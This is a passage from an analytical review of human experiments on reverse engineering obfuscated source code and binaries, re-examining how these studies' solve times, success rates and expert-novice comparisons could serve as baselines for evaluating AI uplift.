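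The study may also have made clear code look harder than it normally is, because the researchers replaced every function's name with a neutral placeholder, except in the version with misleading names. This removed the most informative word from the "clear" code. Each language also needed a different obfuscation tool, and one tool's changes to control flow may be more confusing than the other's, which could exaggerate the difference between the languages.

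### Success, speed and the people who fail

Average times for correct work leave out everyone who failed, so Ceccato and colleagues also calculated each student's efficiency, which is the number of tasks done correctly divided by the total minutes spent, including those spent on wrong answers. *The Effectiveness of Source Code Obfuscation*, an earlier paper by Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues on the first two experiments, reports that renaming cut the master's students' efficiency on the questions from 0.08 right answers a minute to 0.02, and the PhD students' from 0.15 to 0.06. The effect sizes were 1.66 and 1.02 in Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

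The same paper compares the fastest students, because one successful attacker can publish a crack for everybody else. The results were inconsistent. On one question about the chat program, the fastest master's student needed 1 minute with clear code and 25 minutes with renamed code. But among the PhD students, the fastest person with renamed code beat the fastest person with clear code on three of the eight tasks. Perhaps ten people worked on each version of a task, so the best time depends heavily on who happened to be in the group.

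Viticchié, Regano and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*, also report efficiency, but they average it only over successful attempts. They gave 14 master's students and one PhD student two tasks on C programs. One was to find the winning numbers hidden in a 238-line lottery game. The other was to make the client of a networked lottery draw only numbers from 1 to 20, without access to the server's code. Each student attempted one task on clear code and the other on code in which an obfuscator had packed several variables into one larger number, with about 1 hour 45 minutes for each. The researchers excluded one student's data because the recorded times looked like mistakes.

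| Task | Version | Succeeded | Average minutes, including failures | Successes per hour, successful attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find winning numbers | clear | 6 of 6 | 6.5 | 10.75 |
| Find winning numbers | merged variables | 5 of 7 | 56 | 1.61 |
| Change the client | clear | 3 of 7 | 30 | 3.98 |
| Change the client | merged variables | 1 of 7 | 95 | 0.65 |

Viticchié and colleagues conclude from the last column that merging variables makes attacks six times less efficient. For the second task, that figure compares three successful students with one. It also doesn't account for the drop in the number of people who succeeded. If each failure counts as a rate of zero, the reduction is about ninefold for the first task and eighteenfold for the second. Average times, which include the failures, rose by factors of 8.7 and 3.2. The same 27 attempts can therefore give factors from about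 three to about eighteen, depending on the measure and the task.

Success fell on both tasks with obfuscation, and the fitted odds of success were about seven times lower with merged variables. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11) because there were so few attempts, as Viticchié and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion, yet they also write that obfuscation "does not affect the correctness" of the attack. They could not tell students who needed more time from students who would never have succeeded. They consider this irrelevant to a defender, who gains from delay either way. It matters for a human baseline, because only the first kind of student has a solve time.

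A much larger experiment shows how excluding failed attempts affects the measured times. In *Empirical Assessment of the Code Comprehension Effort Needed to Attack Programs*, Regano, Canavese and colleagues (2025) recruited 152 master's students in Turin to find and fix a bug in small C programs. After a 40-minute warm-up on clear code, each student had 70 minutes for each of two obfuscated programs. One program had a single layer of control-flow flattening, either with finely divided blocks or with opaque predicates that disguised the order of the blocks. The other combined both forms.

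Students fixed 74% of the programs with one layer of obfuscation and 49% of those with two. The second layer reduced the odds of success by a factor of 5.4 compared with finely divided blocks alone, and by almost 3 compared with the opaque-predicate form. But among those who succeeded, the second layer added only about six minutes, or 14%. Regano and colleagues excluded failed attempts from the time analysis, and most of those had lasted until the time limit.

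Two layers look barely harder than one when judged by speed, but a larger delay can produce the same pattern. If solve times are lognormal and the standard deviation of log times is 0.5, which is typical of software engineering experiments, the median solve time is 51 minutes when 74% of people finish within 70 minutes. When 49% finish, the median is 71 minutes, which is 40% longer. The geometric means of the successful times are 41 and 47 minutes. The medians therefore differ by 20 minutes, but the successful times differ by only six, which is the difference Regano and colleagues measured. The true spread of solve times in their experiment may have been different, but the 14% increase is almost certainly too low.

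Moving code out of the attacker's reach can also lower success rates. In 2020 a team led by Viticchié tested client/server splitting, which runs parts of a program on a server that the user cannot inspect. Zhang and colleagues report that the participants were 87 students from a security course, who had two hours to make one change to a C program of 1,873 lines. According to Regano and colleagues, splitting reduced the success rate and increased the time an attack took. Part of the difficulty is that an attacker has to infer what the missing code does from the server's responses, so extra reading time cannot fully make up for its absence.

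### Does experience help?

In *Programming Experience Might Not Help in Comprehending Obfuscated Source Code Efficiently* (2018), Hänsch, Schankin and colleagues tested 66 students in a partial repeat of Ceccato's work, using the same two Java programs and two kinds of obfuscation. Zhang and colleagues report that the students had 90 minutes for four tasks, which involved locating things in the code.

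The title overstates the result. Experienced programmers generally understood the code better than inexperienced ones, but the gap was much smaller when the code was obfuscated. Experience may therefore still help with obfuscated code, but by less. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the researchers assigned students to groups at random without balancing the groups by skill. Some of the differences between groups might therefore reflect which students were in each.

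Ceccato and colleagues had reported a narrowing gap nine years earlier, but whether the gap narrowed depends partly on how it is measured. On clear code, PhD students answered 0.15 questions a minute and master's students 0.08. On renamed code, the rates were 0.06 and 0.02. The absolute difference fell from 0.07 to 0.04, but the PhD students went from being about twice as fast to about three times as fast. Because rates can't fall below zero, an obfuscation that slows everyone down tends to shrink the absolute differences between people, even if the experienced keep or extend their relative lead.

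For the change tasks, the gap narrowed on both scales. The PhD students' advantage fell from 0.66 standard deviations on clear code to 0.26 on renamed code. But these figures come from comparing about ten people with about twenty. The 95% range runs from roughly −0.1 to 1.5 for the first and from −0.5 to 1.0 for the second, so the data are compatible with no narrowing. A formal test for narrowing was not significant (*p* = 0.32). With groups of this size, even a simple difference between master's and PhD students would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, and a change in that difference is harder to detect.

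The full set of five experiments suggests more clearly that experience helps. On renamed code, bachelor's students took 33 minutes on average to reach a right answer, both groups of master's students took 19 minutes, and PhD students took 12.5 minutes. The bachelor's students made none of their 17 recorded changes correctly, whereas the PhD students made 60% of theirs correctly. The groups came from different universities, so their degrees may not be the only reason for these differences. But they had the same programs, tasks and time limits, and the pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if obfuscation made experience irrelevant. In their combined analysis, Ceccato and colleagues found that experience had a significant effect on efficiency in the change tasks and a marginal one in the questions. They found no significant evidence that obfuscation altered either effect.

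Regano and colleagues measured skill directly, with a 23-question C test that students took at home and a five-question test on the day of the experiment. Students with higher scores on either test were more likely to fix the obfuscated programs. They also found that skill did not explain much of the variation, which is plausible since the students were all in the same year of the same degree.

Nguyen and colleagues found that students with no Python experience answered 32% of the Python questions correctly, compared with 51% for those with up to a year and 52% for those with more. JavaScript experience made little difference to JavaScript accuracy, which rose from 25% to 30% (*p* = 0.76). They also report that the advantage of experience shrank under heavy obfuscation. But only eleven students had a year or more of JavaScript, and they gave only about 13 answers for each version of the code,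 so one or two lucky guesses would noticeably change the percentage.

Participants in all of these studies had little of the experience that an expert baseline would need. The title of Hänsch and colleagues' paper refers to programming experience, but 64 of the 66 participants were bachelor's or master's students. About a quarter had taken a course on obfuscation. In Regano's sample, 89% had less than three months of reverse engineering experience. Viticchié's students had taken no reverse engineering courses, and Nguyen's most experienced group were undergraduates with at least a year of experience in a programming language.

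A real benefit of experience could easily go unnoticed in such a narrow range. If every doubling of experience cut solve times by 10%, a student with two years would take 10% less time than one with one year. That difference would be hard to detect among people whose times routinely differ by a factor of two. Someone with sixteen years would take 34% less time than the one-year student, but the sample included nobody with that much experience.

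Familiarity with a particular obfuscation may matter more than years of programming. Among successful attempts, Regano's students were about seven and a half minutes faster on their second obfuscated program than on their first. In Ceccato's experiments, practice in the first session helped mainly with clear code, but each student worked on a different version in the second session. A professional who has reverse engineered hundreds of programs with flattened control flow has had far more practice than anyone in these experiments.

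### From students to experts on real targets

Viticchié and colleagues argue that students are good enough for measuring the effect of an obfuscation, because the experiment compares similar people with and without it. Random assignment justifies that comparison for the students who took part, but it doesn't mean that experts would slow down by the same factor.

Obfuscation might slow an expert less than it slowed the students. Someone with a script that detects and removes a known family of opaque predicates could work almost as fast as on clear code. Obfuscation might also slow an expert more, at least relative to their usual speed. Experts may recognise a familiar algorithm in clear code from a few names and the shape of a loop, and if obfuscation removes those cues, they have to read line by line like everyone else. The narrowing gap that Hänsch and colleagues report fits this second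 possibility. So if an expert needs an hour for a clear program, an evaluator can't multiply by the students' 2.6 to get the time for a renamed one.

The absolute times are even less suitable as expert baselines. Many of the tasks took minutes, and the programs ranged from a few lines to a few thousand. A later study of professional hackers, also led by Ceccato, used applications of up to 338,000 lines and gave participants thirty days. Regano and colleagues defend the use of small programs by arguing that an attacker who has found the relevant part of a large application has about as much code left to understand. They acknowledge that finding that part is a different activity, and that they cannot tell from their data how long it takes. They also gave students source code, assuming that a skilled attacker could recover something almost as readable. Their times therefore exclude decompiling,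 which some obfuscations are designed to make harder.

The results are more directly useful for novice baselines, provided the evaluator describes the novices precisely. "Computer science students" covers both the group that completed no changes to the renamed Java programs and the group that completed 60% of them. If an evaluator gave the first group an AI system and compared them with the second group working alone, even a very helpful system might appear to have no effect.

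## Experiments on compiled binaries

Experiments on source code leave out the difficulty of reading what a decompiler makes of a native binary, one that contains a processor's own instructions. Zhang and colleagues give an example. A programmer writes

```c
state = (value == 0 ? 9 : 4);    // 9 if value is zero, otherwise 4
```

and after light optimisation by the compiler, a decompiler may return

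```c
state = (ulong)(-(uint)(value == 0) & 5) + 4;
```

The two lines do the same thing. In the second, the comparison gives 1 or 0, and the minus sign turns a 1 into a number whose binary digits are all ones. The `&` then yields 5 or 0, and the code adds 4. Zhang and colleagues think that only experienced hackers read such a line fluently. Code with flattened control flow contains many such lines because it sets a state variable this way. Professionals also expect a decompiler's mistakes and know how to correct them. An expert baseline for obfuscated binaries therefore needs experiments in which experienced professionals work on these binaries, and hardly any exist.

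### How few experiments there are

The 36 papers that Zhang and colleagues reviewed describe 25 distinct experiments, as well as surveys and interviews. According to the review's tables, 17 of the experiments used native code, including malware and code that researchers had already decompiled. Only six of the 17 used legitimate software with deliberate protections. Teams led by Piazzalunga, Manikyam, Kuang, Ceccato, Zhao and Bergmann ran these six experiments, which had 41 participants in total.

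| Experiment | People | What they did | Time listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piazzalunga, 2007 | 3 | Attacked software that runs only with a hardware key plugged in | 320 minutes; 24 hours |
| Manikyam, 2016 | 1 | Attacked programs protected by commercial obfuscators | none |
| Kuang, 2018 | 15 | Located parts of one virtualized program of 1,357 instructions | 72 hours |
| Ceccato, 2019 | 7 | Attacked applications of up to 338,000 lines | 30 days |
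| Zhao, 2021 | 5 | Completed six code-modification tasks, some on samples of 100–300 instructions | 24 hours |
| Bergmann, 2025 | 10 | Rated how much several obfuscations hindered understanding | 36 minutes |

Most of these participants were not the experts an evaluator would want. Piazzalunga's three participants were the researchers themselves. Manikyam's team called its one participant a "knowledgeable engineer", the second-lowest of four levels from novice to ninja. Kuang's participants came from a cybersecurity degree programme, and Zhao's five had some hands-on experience. Bergmann's paper is vague about its participants' expertise, and they gave opinions about obfuscations without having to defeat them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that only Ceccato's experiment had professional testers attack protected native code for long enough to use their advanced skills.

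The last column gives whichever time Zhang and colleagues could find in each paper: a time limit, an expected duration, or the average or longest time that participants took. These figures can't be read as solve times. An evaluator who cited Kuang's 72 hours as the time an expert needs for a small virtualized program would be guessing. Even a proper solve time from that experiment would describe only one program with one new kind of protection.

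Companies' secrecy helps explain why so few professionals take part in this research. Ceccato's industrial partners let their preferred testers participate only if nobody recorded their screens or made them fill in structured questionnaires. The researchers also had to keep the reports confidential, leave out the size of each team and let the testers veto sensitive details. Managers feared that attackers would benefit from learning how their experts worked. Money does not easily overcome this reluctance. When some of the same researchers offered $10,000 in prizes to people who would install recording software, a Reddit user objected to selling his techniques to a maker of protection tools for less than $10,000.

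Unprotected binaries are easier to study. The earliest experiment in the review, which Sutherland and three colleagues published in 2006, investigated which skills matter in reverse engineering and whether measures of a program's complexity are related to its difficulty. The ten participants included students from a computing school who had received a reading list. They worked on six programs whose source code ran from 6 to 665 lines. In eight tasks they had to find things in the binaries, and in another eight they had to change the programs. The researchers collected command histories and other files from the participants' machines, so they did not have to rely only on participants' memories. The review lists five hours for the experiment, or about 19 minutes a task. That might be enough to patch a tiny program, but it is far too short to represent professional work on a commercial one such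 as Skype, which took outsiders many months to reverse engineer.

### Four years of student experiments at Ghent

Zhang and colleagues tried to close part of this gap with experiments they ran between 2021 and 2024 in a master's course on software hacking and protection at Ghent University. Unlike most students in earlier experiments, their students worked on stripped binaries with advanced obfuscations and used professional tools. In the later years, the students had practised with the Ghidra decompiler in six labs and with a debugger in five. Each round lasted one lab session of three to four hours.

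| Year | Registered / dropped out | Main task on protected code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17 / 7 | Find another valid licence key for programs of about 150 lines | Too few students; recording software slowed their machines |
| 2022 | 36 / 3 | Tell real licence checks from decoys inside two large programs | Too complex for a lab session |
| 2023 | 30 / 1 | The same in one of those programs, with simpler checks | Too few students finished |
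| 2024 | 40 / 2 | Find inputs that make small programs print a given result | Qualitative differences only |

The experiments produced no published estimate of how much any of the protections slows people down, even though 110 trained students stayed until the end and had help with the tasks. The researchers left a full comparison of the 2024 variants for later work. In the second round of 2022, students worked on a logic solver of about 52,000 lines, but the researchers gave them the source code of every licence check, real or decoy, and a file with the relevant parts already labelled. They also told students which approaches to use and banned others, such as trying keys by brute force. Even a successful experiment of this kind would have timed only one step of an attack, without the work of finding the code or choosing a strategy.

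Some of the difficulty was unintended. The 2023 program's source code contained ten checks, but the compiler copied them into each place that used them, so students faced 38. In 2024, members of the research group tested the challenges first. Several did no research on reverse engineering, but all had experience with low-level software, and they had little trouble with code that manipulates individual bits. The master's students found it much harder. AI evaluators could just as easily misjudge the difficulty of a "novice" task if they piloted it on their own colleagues.

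Zhang and colleagues call it "extremely hard" to design such challenges, because there seems to be little room between too simple and impossibly hard. The lognormal model may explain why. Suppose the logarithms of students' solve times have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the session lasts four hours. Then 92% of students finish if the median solve time is two hours, but only 8% finish if it is eight hours. Quadrupling the median solve time therefore turns a challenge that nearly everyone solves into one that nearly everyone fails. Renaming slowed Ceccato's students by a factor of 2.6, and two protections that each had that effect would together multiply the solve time by almost seven.

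An evaluator can therefore easily learn nothing from a short session with one challenge except that the challenge was too hard. From 2022, the Ghent researchers used an easier first round to estimate each student's skill, then spread strong and weak students evenly across the versions of the second challenge, which makes comparisons between versions fairer.

### What a better decompiler does for people

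Tools can change human results as much as expertise does. In *Helping Johnny To Analyze Malware*, Yakdan, Dechand and colleagues (2016) compared three decompilers: Hex-Rays, the industry standard; DREAM, an academic decompiler; and DREAM++, their more readable version of DREAM. DREAM++ simplifies expressions and names variables according to how the program uses them. In code from the Cridex malware family, Hex-Rays printed loops that count characters until they reach the zero that marks the end of the text. DREAM++ replaced these loops with calls to `strlen`, the standard function for measuring the length of text.

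*A Human-Centric Approach For Binary Code Decompilation* (Yakdan, 2018) gives the full results of an experiment in which 21 students who had completed a malware course and nine professional malware analysts answered questions about decompiled functions. The researchers took six tasks, such as explaining how a function decrypts data or generates internet addresses, from malware supplied by independent analysts. Each participant worked on two tasks with each decompiler, in an order balanced across participants, without knowing which decompiler had produced the code. Participants could look things up online, and a task counted as solved if their answers scored above 70%.

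| Group | Decompiler | Average score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Hex-Rays | 38% | 11 of 42 |
| Students | DREAM | 51% | 16 of 42 |
| Students | DREAM++ | 70% | 30 of 42 |
| Professionals | Hex-Rays | 61% | 9 of 18 |
| Professionals | DREAM | 79% | 15 of 18 |
| Professionals | DREAM++ | 85% | 15 of 18 |

Replacing Hex-Rays with DREAM++ raised the students' success rate by 45 percentage points, from 26% to 71%. When both groups used Hex-Rays, professionals outperformed students by only 24 points. Students with DREAM++ also solved a larger share of tasks than professionals with Hex-Rays (71% against 50%), but this difference could be due to chance, as its standard error is about 14 points even if one treats every task as independent. If an evaluator gave novices the newer decompiler along with an AI system and compared them with experts using the older one, the novices might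 appear to have reached expert level even if the AI did not help them.

The evidence is weaker for professionals. They solved 15 of 18 tasks with DREAM++ and nine with Hex-Rays, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.076). Only nine of the 31 invited professionals completed the study, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Yakdan suggests that professionals benefited less than students from switching because they were used to Hex-Rays. Students and professionals together solved 45 tasks with DREAM++ and 20 with Hex-Rays, a ratio of 2.25. The thesis gives this ratio as three, which is roughly true only of the students.

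There are other reasons for caution about the size of the effect. The people who built DREAM++ ran the study. When grading, they knew which decompiler's output each answer was based on, because the answers mentioned variable names. They also chose the 70% threshold by judgment. Still, the students' average scores, which do not depend on the threshold, show the same large improvement.

The students' times are misleading without the success rates. In a task that involved a decoding function from the Stuxnet malware, the median time for successful students was 30 minutes with DREAM++ and 19 minutes with Hex-Rays. But six of eight students succeeded with DREAM++ and only one of seven succeeded with Hex-Rays, so the 19 minutes is one student's time. Yakdan did not test for differences in time because so many students had failed or given up.

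### When recovered names mislead

Names were among the things that made DREAM++ easier to read. In 2025, *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, by Yang, Grandel and colleagues, tested whether machine learning could help further by guessing the names that compilation discards. The study used DIRTY, a tool that Chen and colleagues built to recover variable names and types. The 40 participants were 30 students, nine professionals and one unemployed person, all with some reverse engineering experience. They answered two questions about each of four functions of at most 50 lines. For each function, they saw at random either plain Hex-Rays output or the same output with DIRTY's names and types.

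DIRTY's annotations made no significant difference to accuracy or speed. The estimated odds of a correct answer were 7% lower with the annotations, but the 95% range runs from about 40% lower to 45% higher. People took an estimated 26 seconds longer per question, with a range from 7 seconds less to 59 seconds more. The study rules out a very large benefit on these questions, but a moderate one is still possible. Neither programming experience nor reverse engineering experience significantly predicted accuracy, perhaps because the functions were too short for experienced people to make much use of their skills.

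An average near zero can also hide help on some questions and harm on others. One of the functions walks through a tree of data and calls another function at every node. Participants had to match its three arguments to their roles: the tree, the function to call, and some extra information. DIRTY correctly predicted that one argument was a tree and another a function, but it put the function's label on the extra information. Almost everyone with plain output answered correctly, while nearly half of those with DIRTY's labels got it wrong. People who succeeded despite the labels looked at the line where the call happens and saw which argument it used. Most of those who failed said they had relied on the names.

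Participants nevertheless preferred DIRTY's names to the placeholders. They liked its types less, and on one function they rated the types poorly even though they answered more accurately with them. An evaluator can't use satisfaction with a tool as a substitute for measuring performance.

Developers usually test name-recovery tools without human participants, by scoring how closely the recovered names resemble the originals. Yang and colleagues checked whether several standard scores tracked comprehension. BLEU, which counts matching sequences, had almost no correlation with correct answers (0.08). Jaccard similarity, the share of text fragments that two names have in common, had a correlation of −0.22, so people tended to do worse when the names were closer to the originals. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, had a correlation of 0.23. People also tended to take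 longer when similarity was higher on every score except BERTScore, which had almost no relationship with time.

Each score had only one value per function, so the correlations compare four functions that also differed in difficulty. They therefore do not show that more accurate names make code harder to understand. If the function with the best names happened to be the hardest, good names would appear to slow people down. Three of the scores had correlations that were identical to four decimal places, as one would expect if they ranked the four functions in the same order. A fair test would need many more functions, or several versions of the same function with better and worse names. The study does establish that nobody should assume a higher similarity score means better human performance.

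### A baseline belongs to a person and a toolset

The solve times in these experiments come from people using particular tools. In 2023, the Ghent researchers repeated an earlier experiment in which participants had to use a basic viewer that showed one block of code at a time and had no search function. The Ghent students worked on the same two unprotected programs but could use Ghidra. Much of their behaviour looked similar, but they moved through the code differently. Zhang and colleagues attribute this largely to Ghidra's search and its links between related pieces of code.

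A human baseline should name the decompiler and its version, any plugins, and whether people could run the program or use the internet. A result such as "experts needed three hours" is incomplete without this information. The baseline can also go out of date even if experts' skills stay the same, because a better decompiler may shorten the work. This problem is worse when the tool is a language model, as in the 2026 experiment *Decompiling the Synergy*, because models change faster than decompilers do.

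Giving people and AI systems identical tools can understate what the people can do. An AI system may do well with a text-only interface that a human analyst would never choose, and professionals are often much faster in a program they have used for years. Evaluators who want to make claims about what experts can do should therefore let them use their usual tools. Identical tools are appropriate for comparing skill with a fixed set of tools, but evaluators should not present that result as the experts' best performance.

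### Can measures of code complexity replace timing people?

Human experiments are expensive and often fail, so estimating a binary's difficulty from its code would be convenient. Software engineers have long had measures for this purpose. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent routes through code, usually equal to the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. Halstead's measures count operators, such as plus signs, and the variables and values they act on. De Sutter and colleagues found that papers on new obfuscations use complexity measures more than any other evidence of the obfuscations' strength.

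There is very little evidence that these measures predict how hard reverse engineering is for people, and none for obfuscated binaries. Zhang and colleagues found only two papers that examined the question, Sutherland's and a 2022 study led by Burk, and neither used protected software. Sutherland's participants worked on six programs. With that few, a correlation between complexity and difficulty has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the experiment would miss all but the strongest relationships. Burk's study had 23 programs, which lowers the threshold to about 0.41, but they averaged only 65 lines of source code.

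Experiments on source code give a reason to doubt the measures. Giving every variable a different meaningless name changes neither cyclomatic complexity nor Halstead's counts. Yet on Ceccato's questions about Java programs, renaming delayed right answers much more than opaque predicates did, compared with clear code. Opaque predicates add code and branches, so a complexity score would have ranked the two obfuscations in the wrong order on those questions.

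Compilation can distort the measures in the same way. The original line that sets `state` to 9 or 4 contains a decision, which adds one to cyclomatic complexity. The decompiled version replaces the decision with arithmetic, so its score is lower even though most people would find it harder to read. Longer programs with more branches may well take more time on average, but that is not enough to convert a complexity score into hours of expert work on an obfuscated binary.

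## Observation and interviews: how novices and experts work

Solve times show who is faster, but not what they do differently. To find out, researchers have logged people's actions, watched them repeat old jobs and interviewed them. Recordings are the better evidence, because experts may forget their wrong turns or no longer notice what they do by habit. But only two of the studies below recorded novices and experts working on the same programs, and both used small programs without deliberate protection. Almost everything researchers know about how experts attack obfuscated software comes from the experts' own accounts.

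### Guessing what the code does, then checking

In a 2012 doctoral thesis, Adam Bryant interviewed reverse engineers and watched others work on set tasks. Only four people did the tasks. In one task, participants thought aloud while they worked out how a program generated its keys. According to *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Bryant concluded that they used earlier experience to guess what the code did, tested the guess, and used the result to make a better guess.

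The *Observational Investigation*, by Votipka and colleagues, examined this on real programs. Sixteen people each picked a program they had recently reverse engineered and repeated the process, all but one on a shared screen. Everyone had at least three years of experience and rated themselves at least 3 out of 5 for skill. Participants already knew the answer and showed a condensed version of the job. The sessions averaged 70 minutes, while the original work had taken between several hours and several weeks.

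All 16 reverse engineers started by looking for an overview of the program. Fifteen listed its strings (the pieces of text stored in it) and the library functions it calls. Seven ran the program to see how it behaved. One of them saw a pop-up about the limits of the free version but found nowhere to enter a code, so he concluded that the program must check its licence over the web. He then searched the disassembly for the pop-up's text because he expected the check to be close to it.

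Participants then scanned the parts that looked promising. Fifteen looked for beacons, patterns that suggest what a piece of code does, instead of reading every line. One malware analyst saw the addresses of several well-known websites, followed by attempts to connect to them, and recognised that the code was checking whether the infected machine was online. Thirteen participants also used the arrangement of loops and branches as a clue, which control-flow flattening destroys.

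Once participants had a specific question, they set up an experiment. Thirteen ran the code under conditions they had chosen, and 12 used a debugger. One participant suspected that some malware used Blowfish, a published encryption method, so he downloaded an open-source version, ran both programs on a file of zeros and compared the results. Nine read some code line by line, usually because it was simple or because running it would have been difficult, but the researchers saw nobody read more than 50 lines this way. Participants then went back to scanning with new questions based on the answers.

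These counts include only people who showed or mentioned an action, so the true numbers may be higher. The study also had no novices, who may go through the same phases but do each one less well.

### Experts go back to the same code less often

*RE-Mind* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2022) compared novices and experts directly. Its 72 participants were either students who had taken a course in binary analysis or reverse engineering, or members of top capture-the-flag teams. They worked out what input would make each of two small binaries print a success message, using a web-based disassembler that blurred everything except the basic block under the mouse pointer. A basic block is a run of instructions that the processor executes from start to finish without branching. The website logged which blocks people looked at and for how long.

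The study defined "expert" by speed. The slowest participant who reported reverse engineering "often" or "usually" took 172 minutes for both tasks, and the researchers used that time as the cutoff between experts and novices. The 33 experts averaged 92 minutes and the 39 novices averaged 340, but a large gap was inevitable because anyone slower than the cutoff was classed as a novice.

Grouping people by how often they said they did this work avoids the problem. The average was 301 minutes for those in the lowest of the four categories, 233 for "sometimes", 86 for "often" and 40 for the three people who chose "usually". These figures leave out people who did not finish. Of the 95 people who responded to the invitation, 23 did not complete both tasks.

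The log shows how the two groups spent their time.

| Measure | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for both tasks | 92 minutes | 340 minutes |
| Average number of visits to blocks | 1,368 | 4,326 |
| Blocks never looked at, out of 155 (median) | 24 | 6 |
| Blocks dismissed after one visit of under two seconds | 22% | 7% |
| Typical first visit to a block | 1.5 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
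| Typical total time on a block | 16.3 seconds | 73.4 seconds |

Novices were slower mainly because they made more than three times as many visits to blocks as experts did, repeatedly returning to code they had already seen. Experts were only slightly faster per visit, averaging about 4.0 seconds compared with about 4.7 for novices (total time divided by number of visits).

Experts also skipped more blocks than novices, but on the second binary they spent a similar share of their time on functions that had nothing to do with the solution (8.3%, compared with 8.6% for novices). Experts were roughly three to five times faster on almost every function, whether or not it was relevant. Individuals varied a lot, and seven of the 33 experts skipped fewer than ten blocks, so an evaluator couldn't use skipping to tell whether a particular person is an expert.

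The researchers also found 20 blocks on which several novices, but not experts, spent an unusual amount of time. Sixteen of these had fewer than six instructions. They were often hard because they contained an uncommon instruction or required the reader to keep track of how data was arranged in memory. Across all the relevant blocks, the correlation between a block's length and the total time people spent on it was only about 0.3, which is another reason to doubt that code measurements can replace timing people.

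Professionals can also save time by skipping entire programs. Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 analysts from 18 companies for *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*. The analysts commonly gave low priority to variants of previously analysed malware, which automated scans can often identify. An experiment that gives every participant the same binary doesn't measure this skill.

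### What people read first

All of Votipka's participants wanted an overview before looking at details, but most of Mantovani's experts did not work that way. Earlier research on source code found that programmers tend to go through 70% of the code in the first 30% of their time. Only 36% of the experts did this with binaries, compared with 69% of novices. The five fastest experts worked through the code at a fairly steady pace, without an initial survey.

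The two findings are compatible. Mantovani's binaries had 146 and 207 lines of source code, and people can find their way around a program that small without an overview. Mantovani's website also had no list of strings, which 15 of Votipka's 16 participants used to get their overview, and its blurring slowed quick glances. Five of Votipka's participants also went straight to the main function, where a program's own code starts, when it was clear where the important behaviour began. An overview is probably most useful in a large program, where finding the relevant code is much of the work.

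Most people in both of Mantovani's groups started at the main function and followed the calls from there. On the second binary, 8 of 33 experts and 5 of 39 novices began at the success message and worked backwards. Another eight novices, but no experts, went through its functions in sequence, regardless of how the functions were connected.

Mantovani and colleagues found no significant relationship between these strategies and solution time. Yet their table of individual results shows that the eight people who read the second binary in sequence were the eight slowest in the study, taking between 441 and 941 minutes for both tasks. Reading in sequence may have slowed them down, or they may have done so because they were lost. The group included no experts, but this adds little evidence because anyone that slow counted as a novice.

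In *Decomperson*, Burk, Pagani and colleagues (2022) recorded a much larger sample and found no significant difference between beginners and experts in the order in which they worked on functions. They ran a 24-hour competition in which people had to write source code that compiled to exactly the same instructions as a given binary. Participants could submit unlimited drafts and immediately see which instructions didn't match. Of the 425 people who registered, 159 submitted code that compiled.

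In their drafts, people first wrote an outline of the program, with a placeholder for each function, and then worked on one function at a time. Their edits were small, changing about five lines on average, and 82% of the edits the researchers could analyse changed only one function. Burk and colleagues liken each draft to a hypothesis about how the programmer wrote the original, which is similar to the cycle Bryant described.

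Experience affected results more than it affected the order of work, and its effect varied by programming language. Beginners did relatively well on programs written in C. On programs written in C++, Go, Rust and Swift, people with a year or less of security experience produced far fewer perfect solutions per person. An expert baseline from C programs may therefore not apply to Rust programs, even with the same experts.

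Solve times from this competition would also overstate how long people needed to understand a program. On average, those who reached a perfect solution had reproduced the program's behaviour after 70% of their time and spent the rest getting the compiler to produce the same instructions. For Rust, this last stage took about half their time.

The competition also shows that survey answers can differ from recordings. Of the 49 people who completed a survey afterwards, 80% said they had often used a decompiler or similar tool. But fewer than 20% of the recorded attempts at C functions, and 2% of those at C++ functions, included a draft that clearly resembled a tool's output. People can read a decompiler's output without copying it, so the drafts alone would have made these tools look much less important than they were.

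### When experts run the program

Neither recording can show when people choose to run a program. Mantovani's website had no debugger or decompiler, and the researchers avoided obfuscated code partly because people would have needed to run it or write a program to deobfuscate it. In Burk's competition, participants could run the binaries on their own computers, but the researchers saw only the drafts. The evidence on when people run programs therefore comes from demonstrations and interviews with experts.

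Votipka's participants mostly read code during the first two phases and ran it during the third. Fourteen of the 16 had to move information by hand between the tools they used for reading and running code, for example by copying memory addresses from a debugger into a disassembler. Malware analysts often start by running the program. All five common workflows that Yong Wong and colleagues identified in 2021 include running it at some stage, though some analysts treat this step as optional.

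The analyst's goal probably explains much of the difference. Someone who needs to know which internet addresses a piece of malware contacts can often find out by running it once on an isolated machine. One analyst said he would first try a virtual machine, then a physical one in case the malware had detected the virtual machine. He would read the code only if the malware still did nothing.

Obfuscation can make running the program more attractive. Malware authors often pack their programs, compressing or encrypting the code so that it becomes readable only when the program runs. Seven of the 21 analysts said they run packed malware to unpack it, and one explained, "It's much easier to run it and let it decrypt itself." Two used an external unpacking service instead.

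The choice also depends on whether analysts recognise the obfuscation. Four said they prefer to run malware when its obfuscation is sophisticated, while two said they go straight to reading the code if they already know the technique. The numbers are small, and others may do the same without having mentioned it. Still, these answers suggest that an expert who has seen an obfuscation technique before may take a completely different approach from one who hasn't.

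Running a program is not always practical, however. One of Votipka's participants read the code of a cheap camera because getting it to run on a computer would have taken too long. Even full-time specialists with all their tools struggle with obfuscation. The 24 expert analysts whom Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues interviewed for *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice* (2024) named it as the hardest technique that malware uses to evade analysis. This was despite a good deal of research on the problem, which was the subject of 19 of the 45 papers on countermeasures that the team reviewed.

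None of these studies compares how often novices and experts run a program, or how much time doing so saves each group. Experts are plausibly better at deciding when to stop reading code and start a debugger, but the size of any advantage is unknown.

### Going around a protection

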